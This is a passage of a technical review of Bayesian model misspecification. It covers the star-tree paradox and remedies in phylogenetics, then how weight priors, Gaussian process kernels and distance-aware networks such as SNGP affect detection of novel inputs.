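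They argue that real trees are usually close to the ugly case. The substitution model is wrong for every tree, so the true tree is at best slightly less wrong than its rivals. To test this, they simulated DNA from four species on a tree with a very short inner branch (0.002 changes per site). Some sites evolved faster than others, but the analysis assumed all sites evolved at the same rate. They generated 1,000 datasets for each sequence length.

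| Sites | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 made the results worse, and only the longest sequences were safe. Yang's whale alignment had 10,605 sites.

A rival explanation for the high posteriors is that neighbouring sites do not evolve independently, so the usual models overstate how much information the sites hold. Yang doubts that this is enough, because high posteriors are common in simulations with only 200 or 1,000 independent sites. They would therefore persist even if real data carried a tenth of the information that the models assume.

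### The star-tree paradox

An analysis of evolutionary trees can leave out the true tree. Three species can form three resolved trees, each with a different pair as closest relatives, or a star tree, in which all three separate at once. If the star tree is true but the analysis includes only the resolved trees, one of them sometimes gets nearly all the posterior probability. Many biologists expected each to get one third, because the data contain no information in favour of any pair.

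Steel and Matsen proved in *The Bayesian "Star Paradox" Persists for Long Finite Sequences* that, for any threshold below 100%, the chance that a given tree's posterior probability exceeds it stays above some positive number, however long the sequences are. Some researchers had argued that the paradox would disappear with very long sequences, because the posteriors equal one third when every pattern of letters occurs exactly as often as expected. But random samples of n sites depart from the expected counts by roughly √n sites, which is enough for the paradox to persist.

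In that proof the substitution model is correct, and each resolved tree matches the star tree when its inner branch has length zero, which makes this the bad case. Yang and Zhu show that a wrong substitution model can turn this into the ugly case. They simulated a star tree of four species with rates that varied among sites, and analysed the data as if the rates were equal. The best-fitting inner branch length was 0.010 instead of zero, so the three resolved trees made different predictions. As the sequences got longer, almost all the probability went to one of the three trees at random.

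The posterior also depends heavily on the prior for branch lengths, because p(D | tree) averages over that prior. In one widely used program, the default prior has a mean of 0.1 changes per site for every branch. Yang (2007), in *Fair-balance paradox, star-tree paradox, and Bayesian phylogenetics*, explored a prior whose mean for internal branch lengths shrinks towards zero as the amount of data, n, grows. The mean must shrink faster than 1/√n for the posteriors to approach one third when the star tree is true, but more slowly than 1/n for the analysis to find the correct tree when a resolved tree is true.

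On the five-species whale data, this prior lowered the three DNA posteriors in the table from 93%, 98% and 100% to 69%, 19% and 37%. But it changed the triplet model's 49–51 split to 5–95. With 14 species, it also moved probability to trees that wrongly grouped the sperm whale with the bowhead and right whales. The prior is also hard to justify as a statement of belief, since it depends on how many sites someone has sequenced.

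Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009) found in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* that averaging over branch lengths can also favour a particular wrong tree. They simulated star trees with two long and two short branches and analysed them with the correct substitution model. At moderate sequence lengths, over 70% of the Bayesian analyses produced the tree that pairs the long branches, and more data strengthened the bias. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the branch lengths instead of averaging over them, produced all three trees equally often.

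Not every high posterior is an artefact of a star tree. In *Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome*, 85% of 14,081 stretches of DNA supported a single tree with a posterior of at least 0.9. A statistical test failed to distinguish the length of the inner branch from zero for only 247 of them.

### Adding the missing trees

The direct remedy is to include the star tree among the candidates. In 2005 Lewis and colleagues proposed giving some prior probability to trees in which a branch splits into three or more. For the coin, this means adding the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.5. Even with a prior of one in a million, that hypothesis would easily have the highest posterior probability after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses. Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, it has a definite likelihood.

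Yang objects that unresolved trees, such as the star tree, express a lack of information and do not describe real histories. He would divide their probability equally among the resolved trees. If the star tree had 90% and the three resolved trees had 6%, 3% and 1%, the resolved trees would end up with 36%, 33% and 31%. *Dissolving the star tree paradox* defends the star-tree prior on philosophical grounds and favours it over a prior that changes with the amount of data.

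Rising seas have repeatedly cut the Philippine islands apart, which could divide several gecko populations at once. Oaks, Wood and colleagues (2022) therefore allowed for simultaneous splits in *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events*. Standard methods for dated trees include only trees in which every split produces two branches and has its own date, so these trees receive all the probability regardless of the data. The researchers added trees with shared dates and trees with splits into more than two branches, then analysed two groups of geckos. In both groups, all the standard trees together had a posterior probability below 0.00003.

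Simulations suggest that the larger list does not simply favour complicated histories. When the true tree had simultaneous splits, the standard method strongly supported branches that did not exist, and the extended method avoided this error. When every split was separate, the two methods were about equally accurate. But in the real geckos, the support for particular shared dates was only weak to moderate, so the evidence against the standard trees is much stronger than the evidence for any one replacement.

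Adding trees also does not correct a wrong substitution model. When Yang applied the prior of Lewis and colleagues to 14 species, one DNA model still gave one tree a posterior probability of 100%, and another model gave a different tree 94%.

### Checking the model's predictions

An analyst can use a posterior predictive check to look for errors in a model without having an alternative to it. The analyst draws hypotheses from the posterior, simulates new datasets from them, and compares these with the real one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi regard such checks as a central part of Bayesian practice. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, almost all the posterior probability is on 0.6, which predicts about 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49. The real count is 19 standard deviations lower, so the check shows that the model is wrong.

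With less data, the check can fail to show that a candidate is wrong even when its posterior probability is already close to 1. If 55 of 100 tosses come up heads, the candidate with a 0.6 probability of heads has a posterior probability of 98%. It predicts 60 heads with a standard deviation of 4.9, so 55 is well within the expected range. A fair coin gives one side a lead of ten or more in 37% of samples of this size.

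The result also depends on which feature of the data the analyst compares. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports an analysis of horseflies in which simulated trees differed slightly from the inferred ones in two measures of shape, a sign that the prior on trees was wrong. Yet the parameter estimates were well calibrated in calibration tests of the same analysis, which simulate data from the model itself. No check can reveal a category that has not yet appeared in the data. For example, ten draws of only red and blue marbles look normal under a model that omits green.

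A failed check does not show which tree is right, either. Yang and Zhu accept that one can defensibly say Bayes' rule worked correctly and blame the analyst for leaving out the truth. But they reply that biologists have spent three decades improving their models, and that a method so sensitive to the remaining errors is undesirable.

### Averaging over resampled data

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proposes bagging as a remedy, which keeps the same list of models but makes the posterior less sensitive to chance. The analyst draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, computes the posterior, repeats this about 100 times and averages the posteriors.

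With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, heads lead tails by an average of 100 in resampled datasets of 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 100. Heads are ahead in roughly 84% of these datasets, so the bagged posterior gives 0.6 a probability of about 84% instead of nearly 100%. Resampling only 1,000 tosses lowers this to about 62%. Huggins and Miller prove that, for two equally good models, the bagged posterior approaches one half if the resamples grow more slowly than the data but faster than √n. If the resamples are as large as the dataset, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is still erratic but much less extreme than the ordinary posterior.

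They tested bagged posteriors on Yang's whale data with five substitution models, and measured how much probability the models' sets of plausible trees had in common. Under ordinary posteriors, the simplest DNA model shared at most 0.2% with any other, but every pair of models overlapped under bagged posteriors, typically by 30% to 50%. Bagging also made the results from two halves of the genes more consistent with each other. It takes about 100 times as much computing and gives somewhat weaker conclusions when one of the models is right.

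Bagging can show that a preference would probably change with another sample, but it cannot reveal an error that would occur with every sample. If a model of a fair coin allows only 0.9 and 0.99 as the probability of heads, almost every resample favours 0.9, and the bagged posterior is as concentrated there as the ordinary one.

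## Four priors tested on held-out classes

A modeller can't add an undiscovered virus subtype to a classifier's list of classes the way biologists added the missing gecko trees. But the modeller can choose the prior over the network's weights, and a different prior might make the plausible networks disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, tested this by training small networks on some classes and then giving them inputs from others.

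### The priors and the data

Each network had two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units, and all its weights had the same prior. The researchers compared four:

| Prior | Definition | Standard deviation | Pull on a weight of 1 | Pull on a weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any value from −5 to 5 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Laplace | Exponential decay on both sides of 0, scale 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
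| Truncated Cauchy | Scale 1, cut off at −5 and 5 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.47 |

The pull is the slope of −ln p(w), which measures how strongly the prior favours a slightly smaller weight. Under a normal prior, the pull grows with the weight, while under a Cauchy prior it is close to zero for large weights. The priors differ in width as well as shape, so the experiment changed both at once.

The networks learned from four kinds of data:

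- **Wines:** 178 Italian wines of three origins, each with 13 chemical measurements. The networks trained on two origins.
- **Influenza:** 600 samples of each of 11 subtypes. The inputs were the frequencies of the 64 possible three-letter sequences in each of two genes. The networks trained on five subtypes.
- **Synthetic classes:** 20 classes with ten features that overlap heavily. The networks trained on ten classes.
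- **Digits:** 500 handwritten digits from five of the ten classes.

Some influenza subtypes resemble each other more than others, so the result depends on which ones are held out. So Silvestro and Andermann repeated the experiment ten times for every dataset except the wines, with different random selections of classes. They sampled each posterior with a Markov chain of 100 million steps and used 5,000 draws for the predictions.

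The researchers counted an input as assigned to a class if that class had a posterior probability above 0.95. For comparison, they applied the same threshold to ordinary networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units to get many predictions from one network.

### Novel inputs assigned to known classes

An ideal classifier would assign none of the withheld inputs. These are the shares that each network did assign:

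| Data | Uniform | Normal | Cauchy | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.313 |
| Influenza | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Synthetic | 0.228 | 0.152 | 0.133 | 0.148 | 0.626 |
| Digits | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.303 |

The Bayesian networks did much better than dropout under every prior, and even the worst stayed below the threshold for 96% of the samples from novel influenza subtypes.

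On influenza, the model classified known subtypes with an accuracy of 1 under all four priors, but it failed to reject over 40 times as many novel samples under the normal prior as under the Laplace prior.

No prior was best in every test. The Laplace prior had the lowest rate on influenza, the Cauchy prior on the synthetic classes, and the normal prior on the digits. The uniform and Laplace priors tied for the lowest rate on the wines. The wine result is weak evidence, because the withheld class contains only 48 wines and the best and worst priors differ by just two.

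### Choosing a prior by validation

Silvestro and Andermann advise users to compare several priors, for instance on a validation dataset. But an ordinary validation set contains only known classes, and their results show that a prior's rank on known classes does not predict its rank on novel ones.

They ranked the priors by informedness, the share of known-class inputs assigned correctly minus the share assigned wrongly. On influenza, the normal prior had the highest informedness and the worst rate on novel subtypes. On the digits, the uniform prior came first on known classes and last on novel ones, and the normal prior did the reverse. On the synthetic classes, the Cauchy prior had the lowest informedness but was the best at leaving novel inputs unassigned. Only on the wines would informedness have picked a winner. (For the synthetic classes and the digits, the paper's informedness values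 do not match the rates printed beside them, but these placings hold either way.)

This is likely because confident errors on known classes were rare, at most 2.2% for the Bayesian networks, so informedness mainly increases with confidence. The uniform prior correctly assigned 53.5% of the known digits, against 49.0% for the normal prior, but it also assigned twice as many novel digits to known classes.

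Plain accuracy would have been a somewhat better guide. On both the synthetic classes and the digits, the uniform prior had the lowest accuracy and most often assigned novel inputs to known classes. But on influenza, all the priors had an accuracy of 1, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

The advice can still work if practitioners validate as the experiment did, by withholding some known classes from training. They would choose the prior that handles those classes best, then retrain on all the classes. This assumes that future novel classes will resemble the withheld ones. That is reasonable for a new influenza subtype, which probably differs from the known subtypes about as much as they differ from each other, but less reasonable for a contaminated sample or an unrelated virus. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since testing four priors on ten selections of classes requires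 40 Markov chains.

### One threshold and very small networks

The rates at a single threshold depend on a network's overall confidence as well as on how well it separates known from novel inputs. A stricter threshold for the uniform network might remove the difference between the uniform and normal priors on the digits. Other differences would remain, such as the one between the Laplace and uniform priors on influenza. There, the Laplace network correctly assigned more known samples (0.995 against 0.989) and let through fewer novel ones. A stricter threshold could not raise the uniform network's 0.989, so that network could not match the Laplace network on both rates. AUROC would compare the networks across all thresholds, but the paper does not report it.

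The networks were also tiny. The one for digits had two hidden layers of five units and learned from 500 of the 60,000 available images. Larger networks may respond differently to the prior, and Silvestro and Andermann say this needs further study.

The comparison with dropout is probably too favourable to the Bayesian networks. Silvestro and Andermann tuned the dropout rate but kept the same architecture, and switching off one unit in a layer of five removes a fifth of the layer. On the digits, dropout reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 0.882 to 0.757. They accept that a different architecture might narrow the gap.

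### Class probabilities before any data

A prior over weights implies a prior over classes, which can be examined before training by drawing weights from the prior, running the network on an input and reading off the class probabilities. A single draw often gives one class a very high probability. For example, if the last hidden layer has five units that each output 3, and the output weights have a standard normal prior, each class score has a standard deviation of √(5 × 3²) = 6.7. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 9.5, and a difference of that size makes one class about 13,000 times as probable as the other. If the hidden units respond similarly to every input, the same class is the most probable for almost all inputs.

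Silvestro and Andermann estimated these prior probabilities for five influenza subtypes by sampling weights without using the data. The five classes had unequal probabilities under all four priors, and the imbalance was about the same for each of 500 virus samples. They attribute the imbalance to how the features interact with the architecture and the prior.

However, every output weight had the same prior, so swapping all the output weights of two classes gives an equally probable network with those classes' predicted probabilities swapped. Each of the five classes must therefore have an average probability of exactly 1/5 over the whole prior. The imbalance is probably a sampling error, since an average of nearly all-or-nothing predictions needs many samples to converge.

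### Bayes factors for a class

If the classes do start with unequal probabilities, a high posterior may partly reflect a high prior. Silvestro and Andermann therefore also computed a Bayes factor, which divides the posterior odds of a class by its prior odds:

BF = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the posterior probability of the class and q is its prior probability. In their example, a class has a posterior of 0.93, so its posterior odds are 0.93/0.07 = 13.3. If its prior was 0.20, as it would be with five equally probable classes, the prior odds were 0.25 and the Bayes factor is 53. If its prior was 0.05, the prior odds were 0.053 and the Bayes factor is 252. They required a Bayes factor above 150, so only the second case counts as very strong support. But if the prior is 0.05 only because of sampling error and the true prior is 0.20, the calculation overstates the Bayes factor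 almost fivefold.

Bayes factors lowered the rates for novel wines, influenza subtypes and digits. Much of this drop may come from a change of threshold. With K equally probable classes, a Bayes factor above 150 requires a posterior above 150/(149 + K), which is 0.993 for two classes, 0.974 for five and 0.943 for ten. The test is therefore stricter than a posterior cutoff of 0.95 for the wines, influenza and digits, and slightly looser for the synthetic classes.

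No novel wines passed, but the share of known wines correctly assigned fell from 0.95–1 to 0.77–0.88. On the synthetic classes, the rate for novel inputs rose slightly under every prior, for example from 0.133 to 0.147 under the Cauchy prior. A Bayes factor compares a class only with the other listed classes, so it cannot measure support for an unlisted one.

### Other priors over weights

*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) catalogues many alternatives to the usual independent normal prior, also called the isotropic Gaussian. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) adds another.

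| Prior | How it works |
|---|---|
| Matrix Gaussian | Allows correlations between weights in the same layer |
| Student-t | Lets the variance of a normal prior vary, which makes large weights more common |
| Horseshoe | Shrinks most weights almost to zero but lets a few stay large |
| Radial-directional | Sets separate priors on the length and direction of the weight vector |
| Spatially correlated Gaussian | Favours similar weights for neighbouring pixels in an image filter |
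| Dirichlet scale mixture | Gives each unit a variance budget and divides it among the incoming weights |

The normal prior is the default mainly because it is mathematically convenient. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) finds no theoretical evidence that it is preferable to the others. Fortuin warns that it is not neutral either, because in high dimensions it concentrates on a thin spherical shell. With a million standard normal weights, almost all the prior probability lies between about 998 and 1,002 units from the origin. Fortuin also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm is best on every dataset, and infers that no prior is best for every task.

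Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, studied the weights of ordinary trained networks to find better priors. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than a normal distribution predicts. In image filters, neighbouring weights were correlated. The researchers built these patterns into priors and sampled the posteriors with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

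In fully connected networks, Laplace and Student-t priors generally improved accuracy on known classes. But detection of out-of-distribution inputs stayed about the same for networks trained on digits and got worse for those trained on pictures of clothing. In a larger network trained on photographs, correlated priors considerably improved detection, but only after the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. They do not expect any universal prior to exist.

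The effect of the prior may also depend on the inference method. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors under several less compute-intensive methods that practitioners use in place of long Markov chains. The prior made little difference to accuracy or calibration, while the method mattered much more. But they tested only known classes, and on influenza the four priors also looked alike on known classes yet differed widely on novel ones.

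### Detection from small training sets

A Bayesian network may be most useful when there are few training examples and many settings of the weights fit them. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on up to 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on clothing, Japanese characters and two collections of other letters and symbols. Averaging their AUROC values over the four test sets gives:

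| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Bayesian accuracy | Ordinary entropy | Bayesian entropy | Ordinary distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With 500 images, the ordinary network's entropy was worse than guessing at detecting held-out classes. Better classification may explain some of the Bayesian advantage, but a large gap remained at 5,000 images, where the two methods had similar accuracy.

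The last column uses the same ordinary network with a different score, the distance between an input's class scores and those of its fifth-nearest training example. This score performed as well as the Bayesian entropy at 500 images and came fairly close at 5,000. Much of the ordinary network's disadvantage therefore came from using entropy as the warning signal. A refined distance score applied to the Bayesian network's averaged class scores gave the best overall results, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at 5,000 images.

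Raina and Schmah tuned the prior for these networks, which was a mixture of two normal distributions. They also gave the term that ties the approximate posterior to the prior a tenth of its usual weight, so the results do not show how exact inference with that prior would perform.

The Bayesian advantage was much smaller on photographs. Raina and Schmah used the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet to set a normal prior, then trained the network on 5,000 images from ten classes. Predictive entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary network with the same pretraining. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, reached only 0.69, although it had done about as well as predictive entropy on the digits.

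They blame the normal prior for this failure and suggest that richer priors represent epistemic uncertainty better. But the architecture, the images and the pretraining changed along with the prior. Retraining the photograph network with a mixture prior and changing nothing else would test their explanation.

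## Exact inference with different function priors

Epistemic uncertainty may have worked poorly in Raina and Schmah's photograph network because of the normal prior or because of the approximate posterior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, avoided approximation error by studying models with an exact formula for the posterior. They found that even an exact posterior is not necessarily more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. This depends on the function-space prior, the distribution over input-output functions that a network's architecture and its prior over weights together imply.

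### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which give different predictions at every input. The data come from g, and every training input lies between 0 and 1. Once the data have made h implausible, no plausible function disagrees with g at any input, even outside that range.

For example, suppose h is always one unit higher than g and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each observation then adds 0.5 to the log odds of g on average. With equal priors, h typically has a posterior probability of about 1 in 22,000 after 20 observations. The posterior uncertainty about the function's value is then the same at 1,000 as at 0.5, although none of the data are near 1,000.

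This reasoning is correct if g and h are the only possible functions. Here an observation anywhere is informative everywhere, whereas in Young's example data from one location carried no information about the other. For uncertainty to stay high away from the data, the prior must include many functions that agree on the training inputs and disagree elsewhere. A neural network can represent a huge variety of functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this doesn't guarantee that the plausible ones will disagree about unfamiliar inputs, because the result depends on how the prior divides its probability among the functions.

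### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its mean is usually zero. Its kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much an observation at one reveals about the other. If X stands for the training inputs, K for the matrix of kernel values between them and s² for the noise variance, the posterior variance at a new input x* is

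variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The formula does not include the observed outputs, so for a fixed kernel, an output that contradicts the model reduces the variance as much as one that agrees with it.

With a single noise-free observation at x₁, the formula becomes

variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

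A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′, describes straight lines through the origin whose slope has a standard normal prior. The table gives variances at a new input to the right of an observation, which is at 0 for the squared-exponential kernel of length 1 and at 1 for the linear kernel.

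| Distance from the observation | Squared exponential, before | After | Linear, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9999 | 16 | 0 |

Under the linear kernel, one noiseless observation fixes the whole line, while noisy observations narrow it down gradually. With a noise variance of 0.01, a hundred observations at 1 reduce the variance at 10 from 100 to 0.01. Under the squared-exponential kernel, a hundred observations at 0 with the same noise still leave a variance of 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

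### When uncertainty follows the data

D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the posterior variance as

variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x*) k(x*, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ depend on the new input and on the training inputs. For a squared-exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere, and each k(x*, xᵢ) is a bell-shaped bump centred on a training input. Adding up such bumps is also a standard way to estimate the density of data, called kernel density estimation. The researchers therefore describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the data density. It starts high everywhere and falls only near the training data, as a detector of unfamiliar inputs requires.

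The resemblance is loose. With the researchers' noise variance of 0.02, a single observation reduces the variance at its own location from 1 to 0.02, and a hundred observations there reduce it to 0.0002. The variance is therefore close to zero at a lone outlier in the training set as well as in a dense cluster. The length ℓ also determines the distance over which an observation reduces the variance. If ℓ is 5 instead of 1, the variance at a distance of 3 is only 0.30.

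### Very wide networks

Exact inference with a Gaussian process also describes certain neural networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units, whose output is a bias plus the sum of w_j h_j(x) over the units. Give each output weight w_j an independent prior with mean zero and variance σ_w²/H. As H grows, the output becomes a sum of very many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a normal one. The same holds jointly for the outputs at several inputs, which makes the infinitely wide network a Gaussian process with the kernel

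k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × average of h(x)h(x′)

Here σ_b² is the prior variance of the bias, and the average is over the random weights that feed a hidden unit. Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s, and other researchers extended it to deeper networks in 2018.

The kernel depends on the function that each hidden unit applies. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs with d coordinates, its kernel with one hidden layer is

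k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(c(x, x) c(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where c(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d, and θ is the angle whose cosine is c(x, x′)/√(c(x, x) c(x′, x′)).

This kernel lacks both features that made the squared exponential's uncertainty follow the data. Its prior variance is not constant but grows with distance from the origin. With σ_b² and σ_w² equal to 1 and two-dimensional inputs, it is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 201.5 at (20, 20). The covariance between two inputs depends on their directions from the origin as well as on the distance between them. A noise-free observation at (20, 20) would reduce the variance at (40, 40), 28 units away, from 801.5 to 1.5. An observation at (2, 2) would reduce the variance at (−2, −2), less than 6 units away, only from 3.5 to 3.1.

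### Clusters, rings and finite networks

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression so that they could compute the posterior exactly, and mapped the standard deviation of the function's value across the plane. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low at the two clusters and high elsewhere. With an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty did not track where the data were, even though the network solved the task.

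Other hidden units did better. A network with cosine units has a kernel close to the squared exponential, and its uncertainty map looked much like that kernel's. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near their centres, also followed the clusters, but its uncertainty fell towards the edges of the map. Its prior places the centres around the origin, so few units respond far from it and the prior variance shrinks there.

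Outliers were harder to detect in a second dataset of two concentric rings, because the empty middle and the gap between the rings are close to data. Of the kernels and finite networks compared, only the squared exponential kernel and the radial basis function network left enough uncertainty there to detect them.

For networks of finite width, the researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the posterior's slope to take longer steps. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the infinite networks. When they repeated the cluster experiment as classification, the sampled ReLU networks again made similar predictions in regions without training data. A coarse approximation is therefore unlikely to explain these particular failures, though such small problems provide little evidence about long sampling runs on large image networks.

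The prior over weights matters too. For one network and one set of points on a line, the researchers compared a normal prior whose variance shrinks as the layer widens with one whose variance stays fixed. The network fitted the points well under both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. With 100 hidden units that each output 1, the first prior gives the final sum a standard deviation of 1 and the second gives it 10. Silvestro and Andermann used the second kind, so their larger networks also had a wider prior over functions.

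One could instead decide which functions are plausible and then look for a weight prior that produces them. The ridgelet prior, for instance, makes a network approximate a chosen Gaussian process. But such methods require the user to specify the region of inputs where the approximation should hold. D'Angelo and Henning show that functions drawn from a 3,000-unit network resemble the target inside this region but not outside it. A user who wants high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs would have to know beforehand where those inputs will lie, which is similar to training on examples of them.

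### Digits and clothing

For a test on images, D'Angelo and Henning split a collection of handwritten digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1. They trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images from one pair, and then measured its uncertainty on the other digits and on pictures of clothing. Averaged over the five pairs, the results were:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
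|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

With the ReLU kernel, some clothing images had lower uncertainty than some real digits, and the gap between the least uncertain clothing image and the most uncertain test digit was large. The researchers also searched flat slices through the space of images for the points of lowest uncertainty, and these points hardly looked like digits.

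Yet the ReLU kernel had the highest AUROC on clothing of the four kernels in the table, 0.995, so such reversals are rare. Part of this success may come from brightness, because the ReLU kernel's prior variance grows with the total size of the pixel values, and clothing fills more of the picture than a thin pen stroke. If so, the kernel would help much less with novel images as faint as digits, and it did no better than the squared exponential on the other digits.

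With the squared exponential, no single length scale suits every image. A short length scale leaves unusual digits outside the region of low uncertainty, and a long one includes some garments in it. An intermediate length scale cannot fix this, because some garments are closer to a training image, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are.

Nobody can test a detector on every possible unfamiliar input, so D'Angelo and Henning suggest drawing inputs from the regions where the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. They also point out that if the exact posterior is itself a poor detector for a task, a more accurate approximation may score worse. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that a method approximates the posterior well, though researchers often present it as evidence of this.

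### A prior that generalizes too far

Good prior knowledge can also reduce uncertainty far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning generated 35 noisy points from about two periods of a sine wave and fitted them with two kernels. The squared exponential kernel assumes only that the function is smooth, while the periodic kernel assumes that it repeats, so an observation is as informative one period away as it is at the input where it was made.

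The periodic kernel halved the mean squared error on held-out points, from 0.029 to 0.014. It also raised the average log probability of the training data by 4.1, a factor of about 58 in probability. Both are common criteria for choosing a model, and both favour the periodic kernel. But its uncertainty stays low arbitrarily far from the data, while the squared exponential's uncertainty returns to its prior level.

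This confidence is justified if the function repeats forever, and a warning at a distant input would then be a false alarm. But the model also gives no warning if the pattern breaks down beyond the training range. The researchers argue that this conflict between prediction and detection is general, because prior knowledge improves predictions by ruling functions out, whereas detection needs many functions that can disagree. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on expected error that grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. A narrow prior that already fits the data keeps this limit low.

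In this example, the modeller can avoid the trade-off by multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential with length scale 50, which describes a function that repeats but slowly changes shape. After one noise-free observation, the variance is 0.016 one period away and 0.998 twenty periods away, so the modeller keeps most of the benefit near the data and still sees high uncertainty far from it. But the modeller has to choose the length scale, and data from only two periods contain little information about how long the pattern lasts.

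### Networks that track distance

A designer can build a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, even though this does not happen automatically. The best-known design is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). Liu, Padhy and colleagues developed the argument and tested the method more widely in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty always rises with the distance between an input and the training data.

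They justify this aim with a worst-case argument. Suppose the true label could be anything when an input falls outside the known domain. The safest prediction over K listed classes is then

p(y | x) = P(known) × p(y | x, known) + P(unknown) × 1/K

This restores the factor that softmax omits, the probability that the input is of a known kind. But the rest of the probability is still split equally among the listed classes, so a cat-and-dog classifier would ideally label a fox 50% cat and 50% dog.

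An ordinary network falls short of this in two places. Its output layer bases confidence on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so an input far from all the data can receive very high confidence. Its earlier layers, trained only to separate the known classes, may also map an unfamiliar input to the same internal features as a familiar one. No output layer can then distinguish the two inputs, a problem known as feature collapse.

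SNGP replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a squared-exponential kernel over the features. It uses 1,024 random cosine features to approximate the kernel and fits a normal distribution to the posterior of the output weights. Every other weight has a single value. As an input's features move away from those of the training data, the class scores approach zero and their variance v rises. The network then divides each score by √(1 + πv/8). With two classes, a score of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% if v is zero, but 84% if v is 20.

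Spectral normalization counters feature collapse by limiting, at each training step, how much any layer's weights can stretch a difference between inputs. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If each correction changes by at most a fraction α of the change in its input, a block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, distances end up between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58, which guarantees very little. Liu and colleagues tune the limit, since a strict one would keep the network from learning much. They add that strictly preserving distances is impossible when there are fewer features than pixels.

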